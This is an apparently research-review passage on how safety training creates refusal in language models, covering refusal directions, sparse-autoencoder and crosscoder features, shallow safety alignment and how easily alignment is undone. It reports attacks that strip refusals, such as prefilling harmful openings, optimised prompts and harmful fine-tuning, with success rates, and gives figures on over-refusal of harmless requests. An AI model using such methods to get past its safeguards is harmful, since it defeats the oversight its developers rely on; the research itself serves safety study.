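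Two rows of the table don't fit this well. The base direction made the SFT version of Llama refuse 85% of harmless requests. Du and colleagues suggest that this version was so prone to refusing that even an imprecise direction was enough to trigger refusal, and that later preference optimisation reduced this tendency. In Qwen, the base direction had a moderate effect, and the chat model's refusals depended on it almost as strongly as on the chat model's own direction. The contamination objection could explain this, because if Qwen's base model was trained on many conversations with assistants, the trigger may have been largely in place before post-training.

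The contrast between truthfulness and refusal may also be partly due to how the team measured them. The team gave every model the same text in the truthfulness tests, but used each model's own conversation format in the refusal tests. For Llama, the team also took the base model's direction from the fourth-to-last token and the Instruct model's from the last. These differences could lower the cosine between the directions even if the mechanism were the same. But they are unlikely to explain the whole contrast, because Gemma's base direction had little effect even though the two Gemma models used almost identical formats and the team took both directions from the same layer and token.

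### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The "refusal direction" is the average difference between harmful and harmless requests. The base model refuses only 21% of harmful requests, so its direction may mostly represent a dangerous topic rather than refusal. The Instruct model refuses 98% of the same kind of request, so a dangerous topic and an upcoming refusal nearly always occur together, and its direction represents both.

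*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that chat models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. Steering a model along a harmfulness direction made it treat harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to make the model refuse without changing its judgement of whether the request was harmful.

This distinction helps reconcile Du's results with an earlier finding that seems to contradict them. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* compared the chat model's refusal direction with the base model's activations in four pairs of base and chat models. The cosine similarity was high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones, much as in the chat model. The paper concluded that the direction already exists in the base model and that safety fine-tuning repurposes it.

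An invented example shows how both results could be true. Let h be a direction for dangerous topics and g a direction for being about to refuse, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. In the base model, harmful requests differ from harmless ones by 10h on average, so its "refusal direction" points along h. In the chat model the refusal direction is

r = 0.28h + 0.96g.

The cosine between the two models' directions is only 0.28, but the base model's harmful and harmless requests still differ by 10 × 0.28 = 2.8 along the chat model's direction, r. If requests of the same kind vary by less than 1, this gap separates the two kinds cleanly. So the chat model's direction can separate harmful from harmless requests even in a base model that has no refusal signal.

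The separation is also weaker evidence of moral understanding than it looks, because researchers often take the harmful and harmless requests from different collections, which differ in style and subject as well as in harm. A base model could separate them by subject alone, since one group contains many commands about hacking and explosives.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tracks both kinds of representation through the training of Olmo 3 7B, using copies of the model that its developers released from many points in training. For moral content, it uses three directions, each the difference between the model's representations of moral and neutral texts from a different collection. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, these directions had a cosine of 0.869 with their form in the base model, and by the end of pretraining the cosine was 0.999. SFT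 then rotated them by about 40 degrees, lowering the cosine to 0.757, and later stages left it there.

The cosine between the refusal directions of the base and Instruct models was only 0.155. Random directions matched to the typical spread of the model's activations rarely exceeded 0.070, so the base model did have a weak forerunner of the later direction. Imprecise measurement doesn't explain the low cosine, because directions calculated from separate halves of the requests agreed almost perfectly. The cosine stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 over the last 13 copies from pretraining, so the base model wasn't gradually approaching the later direction. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that alignment training built most of the refusal direction, and supports this by comparing 0.155 with 0.999. That comparison exaggerates the contrast, since the second figure covers change within pretraining only.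 Across post-training, the cosine was 0.757 for moral content, still much higher than the 0.155 for refusal.

Even if the refusal direction is mostly learned in safety training, it may respond to information the model learned in pretraining. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson took 42 pairs of matched requests and swapped parts of the model's activations between the two requests in each pair. Swapping more of the moral content changed the model's moral judgements more, but the effect on refusal levelled off at the effect of swapping a single direction for harm. So the refusal direction appears to respond to a narrow signal about harm, which is part of the moral content learned in pretraining. This causal result comes from one model, and similar but less thorough measurements on Llama suggested that refusal there draws on moral content more broadly.

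Tests of a smaller Olmo model suggest that the trigger appears at a similar stage. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, tested the released versions of Olmo 2 1B on 60 harmful requests. The base model refused few of them, and its harmful-minus-harmless direction had almost no influence on whether it refused. After SFT, the model refused nearly all of them and had a working refusal direction. That direction changed little in the later stages, but refusal came to depend on it more strongly. Labunets also found that a single training step on the first token of a refusal moves the model's activations partly along this direction. The direction may therefore come partly from training a model to start its replies with "I'm sorry".

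For Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and both Olmo models, the evidence suggests that the ability to recognise harmful requests predates safety training, but that the trigger for refusing them is largely new. In Qwen 1.5, the trigger may also predate safety training. There is less evidence that the machinery for carrying out a refusal was also there before safety training. That evidence comes mainly from the three base models that refused when researchers added a chat model's direction, and two of those three may have learned from chatbot text.

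### Old features in new combinations

A direction that is new as a whole could still be made of old parts. To look for such parts, Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations of six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families as the models processed web text. Each SAE had a dictionary of 65,536 features and could use 100 of them per token.

When the researchers applied these SAEs to chat models in conversation, the unexplained share of the activations rose by 7–8%. It was about 9% higher than with SAEs trained on the chat models themselves. Most of the rise came from the change in text, since moving the base models from web text to conversations added about 5% and replacing them with chat models added only 2–3%. The Qwen models showed almost no increase, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining.

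The features might transfer this well only because fine-tuning barely changes most activations, so Galichin and colleagues also examined the tokens where a base model and its chat version differed most. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens in ordinary web text, depending on the layer. The base models' SAEs still described the chat models' activations fairly well on these tokens, but the two versions of a model shared only 10% to 50% of their active features. The researchers call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning changes when existing features become active but leaves the set of features mostly the same.

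They then tested whether drift explains refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They picked the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful requests in the base model, and did the same for the chat model. Only 5 features appeared in both sets. For each set, they found the weighted sum of features that best approximated the chat model's refusal direction.

The approximation built from the chat model's 64 features had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true refusal direction, compared with 0.34 for the one built from the base model's features. Adding the chat-feature approximation to the chat model's activations made it refuse about half of a set of harmless requests, while adding the base-feature approximation made it refuse under 5%. The chat model's refusals of harmful requests also depended about as strongly on the chat-feature approximation as on the true direction. Because all these features come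 from a dictionary learned on a base model, Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes a chat model refuse by activating existing features in new circumstances.

This supports the idea that safety training gives a new trigger to parts the model already had, and the overlap of only 5 in 64 suggests that the trigger changed a lot. The exact number is less informative, because the base model read each request followed by a line break while the chat model read it inside a conversation format, and this difference alone would activate some different features. Another SAE might also have given a different count. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that two SAEs for the same part of Llama 3 8B, trained from different random starting points, shared only 30% of their features. The type of SAE that Galichin's team used was among the less consistent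 types.

The imperfect match with the true direction is a bigger gap in the argument. A cosine of 0.51 means that the approximation accounts for about 26% (0.51²) of the direction's squared length. The other 74% could consist of old features outside the top 64, since the cosine was still rising as the researchers added features, from 0.44 with 32 to 0.51 with 64. Or it could be something the base model never represented, in which case most of the direction would be new. The strong effect on harmful requests suggests that the missing part isn't essential for refusing. But the selected features respond to harmful requests, so interfering with them may have prevented refusal by disrupting the model's recognition of harm.

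The SAEs may be responsible for much of the mismatch. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares SAEs trained on web text with SAEs trained on conversations, using the chat version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B. It took more than 32 features from the web-text SAE to approximate the refusal direction better than a single feature from the conversation SAE did. Harmful instructions are rare in web text, so an SAE trained on it is unlikely to learn a feature for them. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on conversations even captured the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text. Galichin's team trained their base-model SAEs on web text, so we should expect a poor match whether the refusal direction was already in the base model or formed in later training.

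That last comparison would be good evidence that base models already contain most of the refusal direction if it came from a model other than Qwen 1.5. Qwen 1.5 is the model whose pretraining is most likely to have included chatbot conversations, and the conversations used to train the SAE also contained refusals. A cleaner test would apply the same method to a base model such as Pythia, whose pretraining text is public and older than ChatGPT.

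## Does alignment training ever build new internal mechanisms?

Nobody has a full list of what a large base model can do, so some researchers have looked for new mechanisms in small models trained on artificial tasks, where they control everything the model learns first. In these experiments, later training mostly left existing abilities in place and changed how the model used them. The evidence that training builds new mechanisms comes mainly from larger models and is harder to interpret.

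### A wrapper over an old ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, pretrained small models on tasks involving strings of letters, including counting how often a given letter appeared. In one version, 99.9% of the counting questions were about the letter *a* and 0.1% were about *b*. They then fine-tuned the model to count *b* on strings that always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*.

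The fine-tuned model did well on such strings and badly on others. It seemed to have learned a shortcut of counting the a's and adding one. For a string with four a's and seven b's, this gives five instead of seven. The model also appeared to have lost the ability to count a's. But when the researchers removed between 5 and 15 neurons, chosen because removing them helped most with counting a's, the model could count a's again and got worse at counting b's. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) could also still read the number of a's from the model's layers. Fine-tuning had left the old counter intact and added a small step to it, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper.

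Wrappers did not always form. When only some of the training strings had one more b than a, the shortcut sometimes gave wrong answers, and the model could learn to count b properly. It did so only at the higher of two learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. If b had come up often in pretraining (in 30% of the counting questions), the model mostly made more use of an ability it already had. The higher rate also did more damage, making the number of a's harder to find with probes in models that had rarely counted b.

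The team ran a similar test on models that write simple children's stories. They took models that could write plot twists and fine-tuned them to stop, but probes could still detect twists in the models' activations. Two of the fine-tuned models put a twist in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of retraining to write twists, they reached 44% and 56%. A model that had seen no twists in pretraining also started at 12% but reached only 31%, so the first two had evidently kept something from pretraining.

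### Going around the toxic neurons

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same kind of persistence after DPO. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a block of neurons that processes the activations at each token. Given an activation list x, neuron i of the MLP adds

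σ(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

to the activations. The vector kᵢ determines what the neuron responds to, and vᵢ is what it adds. The function σ stays close to zero when x·kᵢ is negative and grows when it is positive.

In GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, the researchers found neurons whose vᵢ made insults and swear words more likely. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer harmless continuations to toxic ones. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights had hardly changed, and the toxic neurons kept the same outputs. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had together shifted the activations away from the ones these neurons respond to. When the researchers multiplied kᵢ by ten for seven toxic neurons, the score rose to 0.458.

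This is reuse, because DPO mostly changed when existing neurons become active. But the change was spread over many neurons, whereas the wrapper in the counting task was in only a handful. Lee and colleagues suggest the difference arises because DPO penalises departures from the starting model and ordinary fine-tuning does not, but they did not test this. Avoiding a swear word is also easier than refusing a request, since the model only has to continue with some other word.

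### A change that acts mostly on unsafe requests

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied refusal under the same kind of control. They built artificial requests from two parts, an operation and a thing to perform it on. Neither part made a request unsafe by itself. In English terms, designing a bomb is unsafe, but designing a bicycle and recounting the history of bombs are not. The researchers taught a small model to carry out all the operations, then trained it to answer unsafe combinations with a single token that stood for a refusal. They used three methods for the refusal training: SFT, DPO and unlearning, which also lowers the probability of the unwanted reply.

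They compared the weights before and after, concentrating on the matrix W that feeds activations into the MLP. If safety training changes W by ΔW, the layer computes

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx.

ΔWx was close to zero for safe requests but larger for unsafe ones, where it pointed mostly in directions that W itself hardly produces. As an invented example of how this could work, suppose ΔWx = 3(v·x)u, where v is a direction typical of unsafe requests and u is a direction that W never produces. Then ΔWx is 0.15u for a safe request with v·x = 0.05 and 2.7u for an unsafe one with v·x = 0.9. Later layers can use u as a signal to refuse.

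W could not have produced this signal, so training seems to have built something new. The geometry alone is weaker evidence for this than it sounds. In models of this type, W usually turns each activation list into one about four times as long, so it can reach at most a quarter of the dimensions of its output. Even a random direction would have about 87% (√0.75) of its length outside that reach. A comparison with ordinary instruction training is better evidence, because that training changed W in ways that stayed much more within its reach.

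The new signal also depends on information the model learned before safety training. The model already knew the operations and their objects, and only had to learn which combinations to refuse. This resembles the mixed case, in which training adds a new link between old parts.

Further tests supported the claim that ΔW causes refusal. When the researchers scaled ΔW up or down, the model's behaviour changed mainly on unsafe requests. After SFT, scaling ΔW up also made the model harder to trick. Requests that tricked the model produced activations much like those of safe requests, so ΔW had little effect on them. The researchers found similar patterns when they compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. But the chat versions went through all of post-training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of safety training.

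### Different training, different refusal circuits

If pretraining had already built a complete refusal circuit and alignment training only switched it on, refusal should work much the same way however developers train it. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tested three ways of training refusal on three models of eight or nine billion parameters. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 16,000 general instructions and 4,000 safety prompts. The second used the same prompts but added reasoning to the replies, so that the model first considered whether a request was harmful. The third was ORPO, a form of preference optimisation that needs no reference copy of the starting model.

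The first figure in each table cell is the share of harmful requests, many of them disguised, that got a harmful reply. The second is the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model refused.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% / 6.0% | 72.1% / 0.4% | 33.3% / 17.2% |
| SFT | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
| SFT with reasoning | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
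| ORPO | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

Adding reasoning to SFT reduced both kinds of error in every model. To see whether the models' internal mechanisms for refusal also differed, the researchers replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from a harmless request and measured how far this moved the model away from refusing. In Llama after SFT, the component with the largest effect was an attention head near the end of the model, which worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, it was a late MLP that strongly supported refusal, and after ORPO the effect was spread over several MLPs. In Gemma, the effect was spread fairly evenly across components after SFT and ORPO, but it was uneven and mostly in MLPs after training with reasoning. In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effect after every method.

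The refusal directions also differed. In all three models, those from SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that training on reasoning installs a distinct kind of refusal circuit, and that the training method shapes refusal as well as the data.

The second conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. SFT with and without reasoning uses the same next-token objective, so the two differ in the text of the replies, which is data. ORPO has a different objective, but it also used a different set of 11,179 prompts. The Qwen experiments may have started from a version that had already been post-trained, since the researchers describe Qwen3 8B as a reasoning model with a thinking mode.

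The contrast between reasoning and the other methods may also come partly from timing. After training with reasoning, Gemma and Qwen always wrote out their reasoning before they answered. Researchers usually measure a refusal direction at the end of the prompt, and if this team did too, the refusal was many tokens away. We would then expect a weaker signal at that point, even if the same circuit produced the refusal later.

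Chance is harder to rule out. The researchers seem to have trained each combination only once, and in Gemma the ranking of components after SFT and ORPO changed a good deal when they resampled the test prompts. Two runs of the same Gemma model disagreed on 18 of 256 harmless requests. Reasoning was the exception in all three models, which makes chance a less likely explanation for that result, but not for the differences between individual heads and MLPs.

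The experiment makes it unlikely that pretraining produces a single complete refusal circuit that any safety training will activate. But the researchers did not check whether the components they identified already had related functions in the base models, so each method could have drawn on a different set of existing components. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) also suggests that more than one mechanism can produce refusal. After researchers edited models to remove refusal, SFT largely restored it without reversing the edit.

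### Concepts that only the chat model seems to have

A crosscoder searches for new features more directly. It is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models at once. Each entry has a single strength f for a given token but two directions, one for each model:

base activations ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

chat activations ≈ b′ + f₁d₁′ + f₂d₂′ + …

Post-training may have created a feature if the feature's direction has length zero in the base model but not in the chat model. Early crosscoders contained thousands of these candidates.

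Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many seemingly chat-only features were errors. They trained a crosscoder of the original design on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and got 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model. Most failed a check of how well each feature also explained the base model's activations.

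One cause is the penalty that keeps the dictionary sparse. Suppose a feature is really present in a model with size s, and the crosscoder picks the size c that minimises

(s − c)² + λc,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best choice is c = s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a feature of size 4 in the chat model shrinks to 3.5, while the same feature at size 0.4 in the base model shrinks to zero. The crosscoder then reports a new concept, although training only made an old one ten times stronger. It can also enter one shared concept twice, once for each model, and so make it look as if one concept disappeared and another took its place.

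Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest entries, about 100 per token. Most of the chat-only features from this version passed the check. Several concerned refusal, each with its own trigger, such as requests for harmful instructions or remarks that rely on stereotypes. Others responded to false statements by the user or to questions about the model's own experience. One feature was more than three times as active for "When were you scared?" as for "When are people scared?"

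These features also affected behaviour. The researchers fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured how much its predictions changed. Near the start of a reply, adding the more chat-specific half of a set of 3,176 features reversed 50% of the change, while adding the other half reversed 6%. The crosscoder did less well over whole replies, where the part of the chat model's activations that it failed to reconstruct reversed slightly more of the change than all its features together. The features therefore miss much of what post-training changed, and the missing part could be new or already present in the base model.

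Even a feature that passes every check may not be new. Each crosscoder entry has a single strength for both models, so "chat-only" means that the base model shows no matching activity on the same token. Suppose the base model has a feature for declining politely, which becomes active when a character in a novel turns down an invitation. If training makes this feature active at the end of a dangerous request, where it is inactive in the base model, the crosscoder may create a chat-only entry for it. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. There is little reason for a base model to do anything in particular at these markers, so existing concepts that training made active there would also appear as chat-only.

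That would also explain how Galichin's team, who studied the same pair of Gemma models, could attribute refusal to old features active in new circumstances. Minder and colleagues say their method can't distinguish such features from new ones.

Joint dictionaries can also miss real changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) studies models fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, where the fine-tuned model is almost the same as the original. A standard crosscoder can use only a limited number of entries per token, and it uses nearly all of them for what the two models share. A small new feature could therefore have a large effect on behaviour and never get an entry. The paper proposes reserving some entries for the difference between the two models' activations.

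### What an old dictionary can't show

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained only on the starting model has no features for anything that later training adds. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) used such SAEs to compare a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model before and after fine-tuning on four separate tasks. One task was refusing harmful requests, with 2,000 training examples. After this training, the model's activations in a late layer had a cosine similarity of 0.980 with the originals, but the SAE features computed from the two sets had a similarity of only 0.707.

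The first figure understates the change. Two activation vectors of length 100 with a cosine of 0.98 still differ by a vector of length 20, which may be larger than the contribution of most single features. An SAE also switches features on and off at a threshold, so a modest shift can change which ones are active. The drop to 0.707 confirms that training changed something specific. But a frozen dictionary can represent any change only as a combination of its old features plus an unexplained remainder, so a new feature that partly overlapped with several old ones would look like a shift among them.

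The counts of switched features don't support Chopra's further claim that safety training, unlike the other three tasks, disrupts early layers more than late ones. The safety model had 30 switched features in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22 because Chopra listed the ten most affected features for each unusual direction of change, and there were three such directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22. Safety training didn't stand out on the more direct measure, the similarity of SAE features, which in layer 7 was 0.898, compared with 0.894 for mathematics and 0.874 for a task about logical inference.

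Chopra's starting model had already been instruction-tuned and could presumably already refuse. The experiment therefore shows what extra safety training does to an aligned model, but it can't show how refusal arises from a base model.

### An old signal with a new effect

Training in reasoning offers a useful comparison. Models trained to reason at length often backtrack, writing a word like "Wait" and then trying another approach. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied this in a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned to reason from a larger model's output. They gave the base model text written by the reasoning model and recorded the base model's activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. They then subtracted its average activations from these to get a direction.

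Adding this direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack more, by about as much as adding a direction taken from the reasoning model did. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Neither made the base model backtrack. The base model's direction also did not directly raise the probability of "wait", so it probably represents something more abstract, such as doubt about the current approach.

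For refusal, the evidence suggested that some base models already had a mechanism for refusing but lacked the trigger. For backtracking, by contrast, the base model had a signal that could serve as the trigger, and training seems to have taught the model to act on it. But the signal explains only part of the behaviour. It was active through much of the text, including where the model did not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Even adding random noise to the activations had some effect on backtracking.

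This model learned by imitation, so the result does not show whether large-scale RL builds more new mechanisms. Akgül and colleagues found that RL mostly changes which token the model picks from those the base model already ranks highly. That finding is about the model's output, and either an old circuit or a new one could produce the change.

### When training has to build something

In the counting task, a model that had rarely counted b learned to count it properly only when its old ability gave wrong answers on the training data and the training steps were large enough. Alignment training probably rarely meets both conditions. Web text covers crime, medicine and good manners, so a base model has probably learned some distinction close to the one its developers want. Developers also tend to use much lower learning rates in fine-tuning than in pretraining, and methods such as DPO discourage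 large changes.

Pretraining teaches a model less about the assistant's own situation. Ordinary web pages have no markers for a user's turn, and before chatbots became common, few of them contained questions to a language model about its own feelings. Several of the chat-only features in Gemma concern these markers and questions, so alignment training is more likely to have built them from scratch than to have built the recognition of dangerous topics. A developer's own rules for borderline requests probably also require new mechanisms, because general text can't teach a model exactly what one company allows.

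Even there, training could have only linked old features. To find out, researchers would have to look for a chat-only feature's direction in the base model's activity on all kinds of text, including text unrelated to assistants. If the direction appeared when the base model read novels or forum arguments, training would only have given an old concept a new use.

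## Why is safety training often confined to the first words of a reply and easily undone?

If a model learns most of what it needs for refusing in pretraining, safety training may only have to change how its replies begin. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found roughly this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which examined two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. Llama's replies to harmful requests opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma's with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The researchers called this problem shallow safety alignment.

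### The first few tokens

To find out where training had changed the models, they compared each chat model with its base model at every position in a reply. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At position t it is

Dₜ = Σ p_A(v) log [p_A(v) / p_B(v)],

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. p_A and p_B are the probabilities that the aligned and base models assign to v, given the request and the first t − 1 tokens of the reply. The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions. In the pipe-bomb example, where training raises the probability of refusal from 8% to 82%, it is about 1.6 at the first token.

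Qi and colleagues collected harmful answers to 330 harmful requests from a version of GPT-3.5 that no longer refused them. They then measured, at each token of those answers, how far the aligned model's predictions diverged from its base model's. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, so the aligned model predicted the next token of a half-written harmful answer much as its base model did. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, later found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 within twenty tokens.

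Part of this pattern probably has little to do with safety. Bach's team also counted the tokens that the base model still favoured more than the aligned model did. The most common were punctuation and formatting. The count fell over the course of harmless replies too, from about 30 to 25, compared with 45 to 35 for harmful ones. Any two good models may also make more similar predictions when given more of the same text.

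Tests of behaviour are therefore more convincing. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening lowered the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Even "I apologize" alone lowered both rates to about 14%. Conversely, the Llama chat model almost never gave a harmful answer by itself, but it produced harmful content up to 57% of the time when its reply already contained the start of a harmful answer.

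These rates count only replies that a GPT-4 judge gave the worst possible score, so a confused or evasive continuation counts as safe. Changing only the opening of the reply mostly stopped the base models from helping, though they did not necessarily write good refusals.

### Why the rest of the reply changes so little

Qi and colleagues' explanation starts from what the training data leave out. People who write example refusals refuse from the first word, and it would be odd to explain half of a bomb recipe and then decline. In reinforcement learning, once nearly all of the model's own replies to such requests open with a refusal, training has few chances to penalise what would follow a harmful opening. The probability of a harmful answer h is a product,

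p(h) = p(h₁) × p(rest of h | h₁),

where h₁ is its first token. Training can bring p(h) close to zero by lowering the first factor alone, even if the second remains close to 1.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that most of the learning happens at the start of a reply, because pretraining has already taught the model how refusals continue. In supervised training, an example pushes up the score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.05 as the first word of its reply, 1 − p is 0.95. If it gives "fulfil" a probability of 0.9 after "I cannot", 1 − p is only 0.1.

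Their proof assumes that p gets close to 1 later in the reply. In the two base models they measured, p rose steeply over the first few tokens and then levelled off at around 0.5, so each of the many later tokens still gets a push half the maximum size. The effect is real but weaker than in the proof. Qi's explanation doesn't depend on this effect, because a model could learn every word of every refusal and still never be trained to stop halfway through a harmful answer.

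### Training models to recover

Qi and colleagues tried to fix this by training the Llama chat model to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. They fine-tuned it on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the target was an ordinary refusal. The other half, the reply began with 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal, even mid-sentence. They also included harmless requests with the model's own earlier replies, to preserve its normal behaviour. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%, and its predictions now stayed far from the base model's much further into harmful answers.

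The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a harmful reply.

| Test | Original chat model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Reply already contains the start of a harmful answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised prompts | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual settings for sampling replies | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| After fine-tuning on dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| After fine-tuning on database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |
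| After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |

Recovery training helped in every test, including some that looked nothing like the training examples. Its effect lasted well after further training on harmless data but much less well after training on harmful data.

The original model looks more fragile than it has to in the two rows on harmless data, because most of the damage came from abrupt early updates. In one run on summaries, the rate of harmful replies reached 22.1% after ten steps and only 25.5% after more than 600. When the researchers raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, only 3.8% of the model's replies were harmful after training on summaries, and 3.3% after training on database queries.

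The chat model had learned to open helpful replies with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the new examples went straight to the answer. Qi and colleagues suggest that this mismatch produced large updates to the model's predictions of a reply's first tokens, which may have disturbed the openings of refusals as well.

Another of their experiments supports the link between a reply's opening words and how well safety training lasts. They fine-tuned the chat model on the 100 harmful examples again, but penalised changes to its predictions for the first five tokens much more than changes to later ones. Combined with a gradual start to training, this held the rate of harmful replies to 4.6%, compared with 89.4% for a gradual start alone. A weak penalty on every token hardly helped.

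Later work broadly confirms that deeper safety training is possible and that it survives harmless fine-tuning. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned several versions of the Llama 2 chat model on general instructions, then measured what they call a "rejection rate", though their conclusions make sense only if it is a rate of harmful replies. The original version scored 21.4, while the version with recovery training and the one trained by their own method both scored 4.4.

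*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that preference training in stages suppressed unsafe text more strongly than standard DPO. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppression averaged 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with standard DPO, so standard DPO also had some effect well beyond the opening.

Recovery training may work only for the kinds of lapse it includes. Lyu and colleagues tested a Llama 2 model with training like Qi's. It gave harmful replies 9% of the time when the lapse came at the start of the reply, but 22% of the time when the lapse came at a random later point. Training on lapses throughout the reply reduced the 22% rate to 3%.

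Models may already have the information they need to stop partway through a harmful reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a chat model's activations distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones more clearly as the reply gets longer. The signal is strong at the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, when researchers insert it into the reply, and much weaker at the reply's own words. Recovery training might therefore work by connecting an existing signal to refusal, although this result doesn't show whether the signal dates from pretraining.

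The format of a reply also affects where safety training changes a model's behavior. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment before it decides whether to answer. The changes from training were spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded afterwards. This suggests that safety training changes a model most around the point where it commits to answering or refusing, which in an ordinary refusal is the first few words.

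### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a more general reason why alignment is easy to undo in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They suggest that language models are elastic, meaning that a little further training tends to return an aligned model to the behaviour it learned in pretraining.

Like the program lengths that Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured, their argument relies on the fact that text takes fewer bits to store the better a model predicts it. A model of limited size that has to compress several datasets together saves the most space by suiting the largest. Now suppose that D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ is the much smaller alignment data, and training adds a small amount of something new. The model then compresses both old datasets a little worse. Ji and colleagues derive that the damage is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset:

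(damage on D₂) / (damage on D₁) ≈ |D₁| / |D₂|,

up to a constant factor. They compare this to a stiff spring and a soft one joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the soft one further. At the Olmo ratio of about 1,700 pretraining tokens to each instruction token, a small amount of new training would damage the model's fit to the instruction data something like 1,700 times as much as its fit to the pretraining text.

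The derivation has a serious gap. It assumes that the model trains on all the datasets together, so the formula would give the same answer if safety training came first and pretraining last. Real training happens in sequence, and recent data usually have more influence than their quantity suggests. The proof also assumes that the responses in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, with a few very common ones and many rare ones. Ji and colleagues call this assumption the proof's main theoretical weakness. Even if the formula is right, a model that fits the alignment data less well has not necessarily returned to the base model's behaviour.

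The argument therefore depends more on the experiments. In one set, the researchers split a fine-tuning dataset into three parts, trained a model on each part in turn, and saved a copy after each. They then trained the copies on each other's replies. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's replies gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, which covered three base models and three datasets, though some gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). The researchers take this as evidence that moving back towards the base model is easier than moving away from it. But the later copy had been through the earlier copy's state during training, so it may have been returning to something it had learned recently. Also, no comparison went all the way back to the base model.

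In another set of experiments, they trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe replies, and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer, but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. The loss could be faster because a model that is more confident in its refusals gets larger updates from data that contradict them, but that doesn't explain why it would end up less safe. Still, unsafe examples teach unsafe behavior directly, so a falling safety score doesn't show that the model was going back to what it learned in pretraining.

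The prediction most specific to elasticity is that more pretraining should make alignment easier to undo. Ji and colleagues tested copies of TinyLlama, a small open model, saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. The copies with more pretraining initially lost safety faster, as did larger models. But the amount of pretraining varied by a factor of only 1.5, in a single small model. Changing what the pretraining text teaches would be a more direct test than changing how much of it there is.

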